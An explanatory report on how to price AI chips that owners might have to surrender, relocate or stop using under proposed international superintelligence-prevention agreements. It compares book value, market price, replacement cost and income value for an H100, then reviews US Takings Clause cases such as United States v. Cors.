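# How to value AI chips that owners must surrender: book value, market price, replacement cost and lost profits

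## What owners would give up, and five ways to price it

AI chips are processors specialised for the arithmetic behind training and running AI models. Companies, universities and governments buy them in bulk, connect them in clusters and keep them in data centres. Some people who fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, want governments to agree to gather these chips in places where inspectors can see what they are used for. Chips are a convenient point of control because they are expensive and only a few factories make them, while software is much harder to track. But owners lose something of value if they must hand over their chips, move them, stop using them freely or see them destroyed. If governments decide to pay for that loss, someone has to estimate how much it is worth. We can call the affected chips and clusters surrendered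 compute. Valuers have several standard ways to price such assets, and these can give very different figures for the same machine.

### What the proposals ask of owners

One of these proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains a complete draft treaty of fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its four main authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. Article V, on gathering the chips, measures them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Any set of connected or co-located chips above 16 H100-equivalents, in computing capacity or in memory, is a "covered chip cluster". Three ordinary eight-H100 servers in one building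 would exceed that limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university lab owns, so the rule would apply to owners far smaller than the technology giants.

Each government would have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find every such cluster, list it and bring it into a facility that a new international body, the Coalition Technical Body, could inspect. Governments need not take ownership. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, provided inspectors can monitor them. Smaller clusters might have to move to a larger site, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. Scher and colleagues give rough thresholds in an appendix, with sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents mostly converted in place and clusters below 1,000 moved.

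Even owners who keep their chips would lose some uses of them. The draft bans any new training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Running existing models remains lawful. The ban may change little for an owner who bought chips to serve a finished chatbot to customers, but it removes the reason for the purchase if the owner bought them to train the next generation of models.

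The fifteen articles impose no duty to pay owners, but the surrounding commentary discusses payment twice. In a note on precedents, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might act through the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, under which the government can seize private property for public purposes if it pays "appropriate compensation" (the amendment's wording is "just compensation"). The appendix describes "storage and compensation programs", in which governments could buy chips outright, or let owners keep control of chips housed at a monitored site and offer incentives such as subsidised electricity. Governments might also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere.

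These programmes are mainly a way to persuade owners to come forward with their chips. Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful for collecting clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents and somewhat useful at 1,000. They give no rating at 10,000 or above, where the owners are easy to find anyway. Their discussion of compensation therefore barely covers the largest owners, who would presumably claim the most. They also give no basis for setting the price, apart from the discount for broken chips, and the later summary of the agreement omits payment to owners.

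Plan A, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, asks for something similar. *AI 2040*, the group's post announcing the plan, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction" and gives no terms for paying anyone. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to licensed, mutually audited data centres called "whitesites". Existing AI companies would keep training models there and using them for business, under a ceiling on capabilities that the two countries would raise together. According to Semafor, frontier development would first stop for a couple of years. Alexander says other countries would receive data centres on their territory and part of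 the future wealth from AI, and citizens would receive a dividend. But these benefits would go to states and the public, and in describing the relocation he puts no price on what chip owners would give up.

### Four kinds of loss

Restricted use appears to be the lightest of the four burdens, because the chips stay where they are and the owner keeps title. Under Article VII of the draft, inspectors could limit the bandwidth between chips, their computing speed or the numerical precision of their operations. The hardware survives intact and only its earnings shrink, so the natural measure of the loss is what the chips would be worth without the restriction minus what they are worth with it. A flat price per chip would not reflect this loss, because owners of identical machines can lose very different amounts depending on how they used them.

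A restriction can also amount to a nearly total loss. Owners must switch off any chip whose activity inspectors cannot verify. Scher and colleagues expect that without continuous on-site monitoring, chips might have to stay off until remote verification matures, and they consider two to five years the most relevant estimate for that technology. They also put the life of an AI chip at "typically only a few years", so an owner could hold title to a chip for its entire useful life without ever being allowed to turn it on.

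Relocation causes a different kind of loss. The owner gets the chips back in working order at another site, but loses money on transport, reinstallation and missed income in the meantime. Receipts and a short calculation of lost earnings will cover most of that, and the value of the chips hardly matters. The interruption could be long, though, because the receiving sites may need new buildings first. The owner would also keep the old hall, because the draft's duty to consolidate applies to chips. A hall built with heavy power lines and cooling may have few other uses. Under Plan A, the chips might even cross borders. On the podcast Buying Into the Singularity, two members of the AI Futures Project discuss "why US data centers end up in Mongolia".

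An owner who transfers title loses every future use of the chips, including uses nobody has thought of yet, so the whole asset has to be priced. The government gets working hardware that it can run or rent out, which offsets some of what it pays. The draft allows voluntary purchase, and it also allows the coalition's Executive Council to require a country that has broken the agreement to give up AI hardware. It does not specify whether private owners in that country would be paid.

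Destroying chips costs the owner about as much as transferring them, but leaves whoever pays the compensation with nothing usable. Owners also can't recover some of their money from the parts, as they normally could with old equipment, because Article V forbids salvaging or reselling components without permission. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's existing chips but decided against recommending it, because they did not think the extra time a cheat would then need to build a dangerous system was clearly worth the cost. Some chips could still be destroyed. A country that withdraws, for example, must either send its clusters abroad to a place under approved control or make them permanently inoperable. The version of the commentary on the If Anyone Builds It website also refers to making it easier to "destroy" a persistent violator's chips, where the report has "disable".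 That difference in wording could determine whether the owner has a claim for the full price or only for lost income.

Before deciding how much an owner is owed, courts generally ask whether a government has taken property or only regulated its use. An owner who keeps title and some profitable use often has no claim. The proposals fall on both sides of this distinction, since Scher and colleagues point to the Takings Clause, while Astral Codex Ten presents Plan A as a "joint AI regulatory regime". What follows assumes that payment is due and considers only how much.

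### Five bases, one machine

In this invented example, an owner bought a machine two years ago for $100,000, expecting it to last five years and be worth nothing at the end. It brings in $35,000 a year after running costs. Similar used machines have just sold for around $70,000. The manufacturer's current model costs $120,000 and does one and a half times the work. The owner discounts future income at 10% a year.

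| Basis | Formula | The machine |
|---|---|---|
| Book value | purchase price − depreciation recorded so far | $100,000 − (2 × $20,000) = $60,000 |
| Fair market value | price of comparable sales on the date, adjusted for condition | $70,000 |
| Replacement cost | price of new model × (old capacity ÷ new capacity) | $120,000 ÷ 1.5 = $80,000 |
| Replacement cost, depreciated | replacement cost × share of useful life remaining | $80,000 × 3/5 = $48,000 |
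| Income value | V = sum of (net cash flow in year t)/(1+r)^t | $35,000/1.1 + $35,000/1.1² + $35,000/1.1³ ≈ $87,000 |
| Option value | chance of success × (gain − cost of acting), discounted | 0.25 × ($52,100 − $10,000)/1.1 ≈ $9,600, on top of income value |

Book value is what the owner paid, less the depreciation recorded so far. The figure already exists, and an auditor has usually reviewed it. But it depends on the owner's initial guess about how long the machine would last. A competitor that bought the same machine on the same day but chose to write it off over four years would show a different book value, $50,000, for identical hardware.

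Fair market value is the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on at a given date. It is based on actual deals rather than an accountant's guess, but it needs a working market and reflects that market's conditions. If new machines had a year-long waiting list, used ones might fetch $90,000, of which $20,000 would be a scarcity premium, the part of the price due to short supply. Whether the public should pay that premium is open to dispute. For AI chips, there may also be few free sales left to compare once the agreement is in force, because the draft would require the Coalition Technical Body to authorise every sale, with a presumption of refusal for buyers outside the coalition.

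Replacement cost is the cost today of obtaining equal capacity. This need not mean the same model, since each generation of chips outperforms the last and buying the old model new would make little sense. It is harder to decide whether to reduce the figure for the old machine's age. The full $80,000 lets the owner resume work immediately, but it replaces a machine that had three years left with capacity good for five. The depreciated $48,000 removes that windfall, but may leave the owner unable to buy anything that does the job. Both figures assume that replacements are for sale. If governments were destroying chips and also capping production, which Article VI of the draft permits, the owner might be unable to buy replacements at any price.

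Income value, also known as discounted cash flow, is the total of the asset's forecast net earnings for each remaining year, converted to today's money. In the formula, t counts the years and r is the discount rate, which allows for both the delay and the risk that the income never arrives. The result depends heavily on r, and at 20% instead of 10% the machine is worth about $73,700. It depends even more on the forecast, which the owner usually supplies because they have the best information, but they also have every reason to make it optimistic. Adding income value to market value would count the same income twice, because a buyer who pays $70,000 for a used machine is already paying for the income they expect from it.

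A forecast of average income leaves out option value, which is the value of being able to decide later. Suppose the owner will learn in a year whether a new line of AI work has taken off, and there is a one-in-four chance that it will have. If it has, the owner can spend $10,000 adapting the machine and earn an extra $30,000 in each of its last two years, worth $52,100 at the time of the decision. If it hasn't, the owner spends nothing. This option is worth about $9,600 today. If the owner had to commit now to converting the machine next year regardless, the venture would be worth only $2,700, because there would be a three-in-four chance of wasting the $10,000. For an AI company, the more important option is probably to expand, by holding sites and chips in case revenue turns out to be very large. Option value is the easiest of the five figures to inflate, because the payoff from such an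 option can be enormous and nobody knows its probability.

### Money spent, dates and assumptions

Sunk cost is the money an owner has spent on a project, regardless of what the project might have earned. If our owner also paid $15,000 for wiring and installation, the sunk cost is $115,000. Unlike book value, it does not fall as the machine ages. It gives a valuer a firm figure to use when a project never began to operate and so has no earnings to project.

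Each basis also needs a valuation date, the day on which the asset is priced. The date matters even within a single scheme because AI hardware ages quickly. Article V gives governments 120 days, but the phased timetable in Scher and colleagues' appendix runs from the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents to two years for the smallest covered ones. Over those two years, the book value of the example machine drops from $60,000 to $20,000. Market prices might shift earlier, once buyers expected an agreement. The direction is hard to predict because a ban on large training runs would reduce demand for chips, while limits on production would reduce supply.

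The last choice is the valuation assumption, a condition the valuer must treat as true, such as which uses of the asset are allowed. Suppose the agreement forbids the machine's most profitable work and its net income falls from $35,000 to $20,000 a year. The machine is worth the $87,000 in the table if the valuer assumes that work is still allowed, but $49,700 if the valuer assumes it is forbidden. In the second case, the valuer would also remove the option value if the agreement prohibited the new line of work. A government that paid the lower figure would save $37,300, and the owner would bear the part of the loss that the government's own rule caused.

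## One H100 chip valued five ways

Nvidia's H100 is a convenient test case because the draft treaty uses it as the unit of computing capacity and several firms track its rental price. It is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI work. Nvidia introduced it in 2022, after the V100 and the A100, and now sells the faster Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Suppose a company bought one H100 for $30,000 in December 2023 and must surrender it in working order in December 2026. The price is realistic, since the cloud company CoreWeave paid about that much for its H100s, according to Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips*.

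### Book value

Under straight-line depreciation, the owner spreads the purchase price evenly over the chip's useful life. After three years, the H100's book value is $7,500 if the owner estimated a four-year life, $12,000 if five years and $15,000 if six.

Large cloud companies commonly depreciated servers over three or four years and now use five or six, according to Cooper's *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026). *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) lists the current lives from company filings: six years at Microsoft, Alphabet and CoreWeave, five and a half at Meta, and five for part of Amazon's fleet. On Meta's schedule, the example chip would have a book value of about $13,600. Microsoft's figure comes from a 2023 filing, and *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the company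 has since extended the lifespans of its data centres.

Amazon, by contrast, cut the life of a subset of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five on 1 January 2025. Its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 give the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, as the reason. Accountants apply such a change only to future years, so a chip that spent one year on the six-year schedule and two on the shorter one would have a book value of $12,500, slightly more than if the owner had chosen five years from the start. Amazon also recorded about $920 million in accelerated depreciation and related charges on equipment it had decided to retire early. Such a charge can reduce a machine's book value to zero even when other companies would still pay for the machine.

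In the same reporting season, Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers. Cooper does not conclude that one of the two companies must be wrong, because accounting rules define useful life as how long the particular company expects to use the asset. A company that plans to sell early should also estimate the resale price and depreciate only the difference between that and the original cost. If our owner meant to sell the H100 after four years for $6,000, it would write off $6,000 a year and show a book value of $12,000 today, the same as an owner who planned to scrap the chip after five years.

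The investor Michael Burry is more critical and estimates that the industry will understate its depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Unrecorded depreciation stays in book value, so if Burry is right, a government paying book value would overpay by the same amount. Cooper finds the companies' estimates of useful life reasonable, partly because a company that sets them too long must later explain a loss to investors when it retires the equipment. A compensation scheme based on book value would weaken that check, because an owner with an inflated book value would receive a payment instead of reporting a loss. A government could impose one depreciation schedule on all owners, or use the schedules in force before anyone proposed the scheme.

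### Used-chip prices

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked second-hand prices because they were buying used chips. They built a cluster of 128 used V100s, the DumpsterCluster, and ran AI models on it for a year. They put the price of a used H100, without a server, at $18,500 in March 2026. That is more than any of the book values above and a fair starting point for the chip's market value.

That price is also from March 2026, nine months before the valuation date. Cao and colleagues fitted a curve to how chip prices fall with age, P(t) = P₀ · exp(−(t/τ)^β), where P₀ is the launch price, t is the number of months since release, τ sets how quickly the price falls, and a β above 1 means that the chip loses value faster as it ages. For the A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, they found τ = 61.7 and β = 4.66. If the H100 followed the same curve from its announcement in March 2022, it would lose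 about a third of its price between March and December 2026, and a used one would now sell for about $12,600. The true figure may be higher, because rents rose over part of that period.

Sellers also ask very different prices for the same model. Cao and colleagues found the 40-gigabyte A100 on eBay at $1,900. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) cites a Reddit comment that put it at $2,000 to $4,000 and specialist dealers who asked about $7,800 for refurbished units. Laurent warns that these are asking prices, which depend on the chip's condition and the sales channel. A dealer's price may also include testing and a warranty that the surrendering owner would not provide.

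Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* reports that in mid-2024 used H100s sold for as much as $50,000, while new ones retailed for $25,000 to $40,000. At that top price, buyers were paying a scarcity premium of at least $10,000 to avoid the wait. If our owner had surrendered the chip then, its market-value claim could have been well above what it had paid six months earlier.

Valuers may soon have better evidence. In July 2026, Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s, and *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports requests for anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips. Records of completed sales of that size would be far more useful to a valuer than eBay listings, because most surrendered compute would come in large lots.

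### Which rental price to trust

Far more companies rent H100s than buy them second-hand, so rents are easier to observe than resale prices, but measures of rent still differ. In mid-October 2026, one index stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, or 29% more. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) explains how each figure was calculated. The index covers completed rentals at "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI chips. It gives more weight to high-volume rentals and adjusts for unusually large deviations. The median covers 36 advertised rates from 34 providers and counts each rate equally, however many chips the provider rented out.

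Advertised rates are for on-demand rental, where a customer can rent a chip by the hour and stop at any time. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* says that providers rarely change these prices, so they stay flat for months and then jump. In the meantime, the number of idle chips varies. Most of the market's volume goes through contracts of six months or longer, which the two sides negotiate privately, usually without publishing the price.

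A valuer should generally prefer the $2.74, because customers actually paid it. The advertised price can still help show what one owner earned, provided the valuer also counts the idle hours. An owner who charges $3.53 and rents out the chip 78% of the time takes in about as much as one who charges $2.74 and rents it out all the time. The valuer should check whether a claim multiplies the advertised price by every hour of the year, as if the chip were never idle. The index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which combines short-term and contract prices, also supports the lower figure. It showed $2.82 for the H100 around the middle of 2026.

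For a chip with several years left, the best evidence would be the price of a rental contract of about that length. Neither October figure measures the price of second-hand hardware, as EconoTimes points out, so a valuer can use rent only to forecast the chip's income.

### Replacement cost, with the same chip or a newer one

According to Philpot, a new H100 cost $25,000 to $40,000 from mid-2024 into early 2026, so $30,000 remains a plausible price for a like-for-like replacement. If the old chip has used up three years of a six-year life, its depreciated replacement cost is $15,000. This equals its book value on a six-year schedule, as it always does when the price of a new chip has not changed. The owner could instead buy another used H100 at the market value of $18,500.

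The cost of replacing an H100's capacity with B200s depends on how much faster the B200 is. Cao and colleagues measured how many tokens (fragments of words) each chip could process per second. On a small language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), a B200 processed 62,651 tokens per second and an H100 processed 29,343, a ratio of 2.14. On a model with 70 billion parameters, eight B200s were only 1.86 times as fast as eight H100s. An eight-chip B200 system costs about $600,000, or $75,000 per chip. Dividing $75,000 by the two ratios gives $35,100 and $40,300 for one H100's worth of capacity, both more than the $30,000 price of a new H100.

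The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the $75,000 includes a share of the server and the H100 prices do not. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), gives a lower price for similar hardware. It puts the cost of deploying a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at about $4.5 million, two thirds of which is for the rack itself. The rack therefore costs about $41,700 per chip, or $19,500 to $22,400 per H100 replaced if its chips perform like the B200s in the test.

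The lower price dates from January 2026. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers were then raising prices by much more than their costs had risen, so an owner who relied on the January figure in December would probably have too little to buy a replacement. Cao and colleagues also tested the B200 with newer software than the H100, which favors the B200. If up-to-date software sped up the H100 as well, the owner would need more Blackwell capacity to replace it, and the cost would rise. Allowing for six-year wear halves both ends of the range, to about $9,800 and $20,100.

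### Income value

To value the chip from its forecast income, a valuer needs the rent per hour in each year (p), the share of hours someone rents the chip (u), the yearly running cost (c), the remaining life and the discount rate (r). A year has 8,760 hours, so the chip's value is V = sum of (8,760 × u × p − c)/(1 + r)^t over the remaining years t.

Holding the rent at $2.74 would be too generous, because rents are expected to fall. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by the data company Ornn, estimates that renting an H100 on a one-year contract costs 86% of the one-month price per hour, and on a three-year contract 68%. If the first year costs 86%, the second and third must average about 59% to bring the three-year average down to 68%. Applying these percentages to $2.74 gives $2.36 an hour in the first year and $1.62 in each of the next two. These figures are rough, because Ornn's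 percentages refer to its own one-month price and are based on analysts' estimates rather than prices anyone has committed to.

Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that the 72-chip rack costs about $200,000 a year to run, or $2,800 per chip, covering electricity, maintenance, networking and other items. The rent also has to cover the building, power lines and cooling, which account for the remaining third of the rack's deployment cost, or about $20,800 per chip. Recovering that sum over 15 years at 10% takes another $2,700 a year, bringing the total to $5,500 per chip per year.

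The base case assumes customers rent the chip 80% of the time, which was the average occupancy Ornn recorded for A100s between March and September 2026. It also assumes three more years of life and a 10% discount rate. The chip earns about $11,000 after costs in the first year and $5,900 in each of the next two, which gives it an income value of $19,300. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Base case | Less favourable | More favourable |
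|---|---|---|---|
| Rent before the expected fall | $2.74 → $19,300 | $2.10 → $11,600 | $3.53 → $28,800 |
| Share of hours rented | 80% → $19,300 | 60% → $11,000 | 100% → $27,500 |
| Yearly running cost | $5,500 → $19,300 | $8,000 → $13,100 | $2,800 → $26,000 |
| Remaining life | 3 years → $19,300 | 1 year → $10,000 | 5 years → $23,900 |
| Discount rate | 10% → $19,300 | 25.4% → $15,500 | 5.9% → $20,600 |

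An owner who also ignored the expected fall in rents, and simply projected $2.74 for three years, would claim $34,100.

The discount rates come from Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*. CoreWeave borrowed at about 5.9% for a project in which Meta had committed to pay for the computing capacity, while its ordinary unsecured bonds yielded about 10%. Nishball and colleagues also model a neocloud that rents out chips on one-year contracts, and expect it to earn 25.4% a year if Nvidia guarantees a minimum revenue and 40.7% if nobody does. A valuer can justify the low rate for a chip whose rent a strong company has contracted to pay, and a higher rate for a chip whose owner must find new customers every year. The choice of rate matters less here than for a longer-lived asset, because more than half of the value comes in the first year.

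The right deduction for running costs depends on whether the owner can let the hall space to someone else. If it can, the H100's rent no longer has to cover the building, and the deduction should be $5,500. If the hall stands empty, as it might once inspectors have moved the chips, the owner still pays for the building and loses closer to $26,000 than to $19,300. A scheme that compensated owners separately for empty halls would have to deduct the full $5,500, or it would pay for the same building twice.

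Small disagreements add up when they all favour one side. With the starting rent still at $2.74, full occupancy, $2,800 of running costs, five more years and a 5.9% discount rate give a value of $49,800. The less favourable inputs from those four rows give $3,500. An advocate could defend each of these choices separately, which is a good reason for a scheme to fix the inputs before anyone files a claim.

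An option to expand belongs to a company's plans and sites more than to one chip, so option value adds nothing here.

### How long does a chip last?

Remaining life affects almost every figure so far, and specialists disagree widely about it. Kshirsagar, who directs the technology policy clinic at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argued in October 2025 that AI chips have a useful life of one to three years. If so, our H100 has reached the end of its life, and its book value and income value are both zero.

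One of Kshirsagar's two reasons was physical wear. An unnamed Google architect had estimated that heat and electrical stress would destroy a busy chip within one or two years, or three at most. Operators' records do not support this. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) cites a research cluster whose operators replaced six cards in all, a rate of 0.36% a year for A100s and 0.82% for H100s. The H100 figure covers only 146 days, but the A100 figure covers almost two and a half years. A widely quoted 9% failure rate for Meta's H100s counts interrupted jobs, most of which needed only a restart. Cao and colleagues lost one GPU in a year out of 128 old V100s in the DumpsterCluster, although they had stress-tested the chips and discarded the weak ones beforehand.

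The other reason was obsolescence, where Kshirsagar had a stronger case. Nvidia had argued that older chips will always find buyers because data centres can move them to less demanding work. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (December 2025), Kshirsagar replied that there were too few of these buyers to absorb the supply, that each new generation would lower the value of the last, and that a data centre short of electricity would do better to power newer chips. Rental prices seemed to support this argument. The H100 had fallen from more than $8 an hour to $2.10 and the A100 to $1.35, which Kshirsagar described as little more than the cost of operating them.

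That description was too bleak even then. Using the running costs above, including the hall, an H100 rented 80% of the time breaks even at about $0.78 an hour. Kshirsagar also cited an index on which Blackwell chips were roughly 25 times as efficient. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, the B200 did about twice the work of an H100, and its operating cost per token on the small model was about a third lower at American electricity prices. An advantage of that size will eventually push H100s out of crowded data centres, but it gives owners with spare power little reason to throw them away.

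Then rents rose. SemiAnalysis found that one-year H100 contracts went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that some customers were renewing at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier. Ornn's index of short-term rents for the A100, already a six-year-old model, rose 20% between March and September 2026, and occupancy went from 74% to 90% even though providers were offering 13% more capacity. Both firms sell data to this industry, and SemiAnalysis also arranges rentals, so neither is disinterested. But the rise was large, and it went against what most analysts had predicted.

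How much of the rise will last is uncertain. SemiAnalysis attributes it to surging demand for AI and a shortage of memory and new servers, and the shortage can end. Ornn does not claim to know why A100s became fully rented. It estimates that H100 rents in the fourth and fifth years from now will be less than half of today's one-month price. Rajgopal (2026) adds in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that an old chip still working does not prove that its owner's accounts are right or that the investment has paid off. The evidence from 2026 makes a three-year limit for the H100 hard to defend. It is consistent with six years but cannot yet confirm that figure.

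The disagreement is partly about whose use counts. Cao and colleagues say that data centres typically keep a GPU for about three years, in line with its warranty. Zeoli points out that Google's cloud kept Nvidia's P100 for nine years after launch and Microsoft's kept the V100 for eight. In the case Cooper describes, an owner that replaces a GPU after three years can depreciate it over that time and still expect a good resale price, because the chip's working life is longer than its first use.

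### Can rents rise while resale prices collapse?

Cao and colleagues found that by March 2026 the 40-gigabyte A100 had lost 84% of its launch price and the V100 had lost 99%. These falls are compatible with rising rents because they cover different periods. The A100's price began falling at its launch in May 2020, while its rent began rising in March 2026, the month of Cao and colleagues' last price. H100 rents are also still far below their early peak.

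A chip's price can fall while its rent goes up, because each year leaves it less time to earn. Suppose a chip earns $10,000 a year after costs and has three years left. Ignoring discounting, it is worth $30,000. A year later, its annual earnings have risen 20% to $12,000, but it has only two years left, so its value has fallen 20% to $24,000.

The V100 did become obsolete in a stricter sense. A single V100 has too little memory to run a 70-billion-parameter model, so the DumpsterCluster had to split one across at least 16 cards. In August 2025, Nvidia dropped support for the V100 in new versions of its software. Buyers still paid $60 a card, but mainly where electricity was cheap. An owner surrendering V100s would receive almost nothing at market value, even if the chips were doing useful work.

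Used chip prices look low compared with the rents. A used A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory cost $5,800 in March 2026. At $1.35 an hour, the rent CITP had reported three months earlier, a fully booked one would earn that much in about six months, before costs. The H100 would take about eleven months to earn its $18,500 price at $2.35 an hour. If any buyer could collect those rents, buyers should have bid the prices up, but most can't, because they would also need a server, a powered and cooled hall, and customers. CITP made this point to explain why used chips have few buyers. It also means that a chip already installed and rented out is worth more to its owner than the same chip in a box. A scheme that paid only the boxed chip's price would not compensate the owner for that difference.

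### The results

Every depreciated figure in the table below assumes a six-year life, and the income value assumes the three years that remain. The ranges come from the alternatives above. Five of the seven main figures fall between $15,000 and $19,300, closer together than one might expect from the arguments over method. Paying for a replacement without deducting for age roughly doubles the compensation.

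| Basis | Main figure | Range | What moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book value | $15,000 | $7,500–$15,000 | Useful life of four to six years |
| Fair market value | $18,500 | $12,600–$18,500 | How far prices have fallen since March 2026 |
| Replacement with a new H100 | $30,000 | $25,000–$40,000 | Dealer's price |
| The same, depreciated | $15,000 | $12,500–$20,000 | Dealer's price and share of life remaining |
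| Replacement with equal Blackwell capacity | $35,100 | $19,500–$40,300 | Price of the newer chip |
| The same, depreciated | $17,600 | $9,800–$20,100 | Price of the newer chip and share of life remaining |
| Income value | $19,300 | $3,500–$49,800 | Occupancy, running costs and remaining life |

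## A tugboat and a laundry taken in wartime: the American market-value rule

An American court valuing a surrendered H100 would start with the price of used H100s. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires "just compensation", which the Supreme Court has generally read to mean fair market value on the day of the taking. The owner's purchase price, accounts and forecasts matter only as evidence of what a buyer would have paid.

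Courts base compensation on what the owner loses rather than what the taker gains. A government would therefore not owe extra for a cluster it especially wanted to put under inspection, nor could it pay less because it planned to scrap the chips. In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), a case about a warehouse, Justice Owen Roberts wrote that destroying property is equivalent to taking it.

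But compensation covers only part of the owner's loss. When the government takes full title, Roberts explained, it excludes future profits, moving expenses and the goodwill attached to a location. He conceded that any owner would consider these before agreeing to sell and that the results are often harsh, but he thought only Congress could provide a remedy. A cloud company that lost its chips could therefore claim their market price but not the profits it expected from its business.

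The U.S. Supreme Court issued the newest decision on the subject, *Pung v. Isabella County*, on 23 June 2026. The Michigan county had foreclosed on a family's house over $2,241.93 in unpaid property tax and sold it at auction for $76,008, although the county had assessed it at $194,400. The family wanted compensation based on market value. The Court held that after a fairly conducted tax sale, the starting point for compensation is the auction price, so the owner gets whatever remains once the tax is paid. It sent the case back to a lower court, which may consider whether this sale was fair if the family raised that argument in time.

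Pung probably changes little for chip owners. Justice Samuel Alito's opinion keeps market value as the default when the government takes property for a public use, and the family's own lawyers read it that way in *Pung decided just compensation may not always mean fair market value* (2026). Alito reasoned in part that people who owe tax can usually avoid the auction by borrowing against the house or selling it themselves. A chip owner under an international agreement would have no debt to pay off and could not avoid the surrender in these ways. If a government auctioned surrendered chips to the few operators of approved sites and gave the owners the proceeds, the owners would have a good argument that it still owed them the market price.

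### A tug with eight prices

*United States v. Cors* (1949), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a tug that was 47 years old when the Coast Guard sold it to the highest bidder in March 1942. The buyer, who had experience repairing boats, did much of the work on it himself, with a crew of four, and took it to New York. In October the War Shipping Administration requisitioned the tug for the Navy, which used it as a floating steam plant to heat fuel oil and pump it into warships.

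| Price | Amount |
|---|---|
| Winning bid in March 1942 | $2,875 |
| Owner's total spending, including repairs | $8,574.78 |
| Government's offer | $9,000 |
| Amount the government accepted in court that it owed | $10,500 |
| Market value according to the Court of Claims | $15,500 |
| Owner's claim | $20,000 |
| Estimated original cost | $45,000 |
| Estimated replacement cost | $56,000 |

The owner took three quarters of the $9,000, as the law allowed, and sued for the rest of his $20,000. The Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the federal government, had little evidence of the tug's market value. Only six tugs had sold in or near the port over a year and a half, and none closely resembled the MacArthur. The court valued the tug at $15,500 and found that $5,000 of this was due to the war, partly because harbour traffic was busier and partly because the government itself needed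 ships. It did not try to separate these causes, because it thought an owner should get whatever other buyers would have paid.

The law under which the government took the tug required just compensation but barred payment for any value added by "the causes necessitating the taking". The Supreme Court reversed the award by five votes to four, holding that on these facts the Fifth Amendment led to the same result as the statute. Justice William Douglas reasoned that in an emergency the government's demand exceeds supply and raises the price of whatever it needs, so an owner who collects the higher price is profiting from public urgency. He called that price "a hold-up value, not a fair market value". Courts already treated land this way, awarding nothing extra when a plot's price rose because people expected the government to need it for a project.

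The Court took its test from an advisory board of three judges. A valuer must deduct any rise in price that comes from the government's need for the ships it is taking, from its earlier takings of similar ships, or from the likelihood of future takings. The owner keeps any general rise in prices or earnings. The deduction applies only to the market in which the government is buying. Its need for cargo ships might push up the price of rowboats, but the owner of a requisitioned rowboat would lose only the increase that came from the government's demand for rowboats and boats that do similar work.

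Judge Learned Hand, a member of the board, had worried at a hearing that without such a rule, a government that foresaw a shortage would have to immediately seize everything it might need, or leave it with the owners and pay them more once the shortage arrived. Hand did not say whether the Constitution protected the owners' profit from a shortage.

Justice Felix Frankfurter, who wrote for three of the four dissenters, thought the majority was wrong to attribute the price rise to the government's demand. When the government takes the first few tugs, he reasoned, its need has not yet affected the price. The remaining tugs then become more valuable because tug operators need them, and the price would rise just as much if a growing private company had bought the same boats. Frankfurter agreed that owners should not gain from speculation about a government purchase, but nobody had reason to speculate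 on the MacArthur, which the government had sold only seven months earlier. He also doubted that anyone could work out how much of a wartime price rise the government had caused.

Frankfurter's argument works well for one old tug that the Navy wanted for its boiler. It is weaker when the government removes most of the supply, because no private company would have done that.

The case went back to the Court of Claims, which collected better evidence. New York Harbor had 525 tugs, and the government had acquired 41 of them, or 8%. It had acquired only four of the 80 that could do the same kind of work as the MacArthur. In April 1951, Judge Whitaker concluded for the majority that these acquisitions had little effect on prices and that the court had been wrong to say earlier that the government took many tugs.

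The government replied that its war effort had also caused the boom in harbour traffic. Whitaker agreed that it largely had, but treated the boom as a general improvement in business, from which the owner was entitled to benefit. He also ignored any price increase before March 1942, since the government had already collected it when it sold the tug. He could not measure the rest of the increase, so he called it negligible and awarded the full $15,500 with interest.

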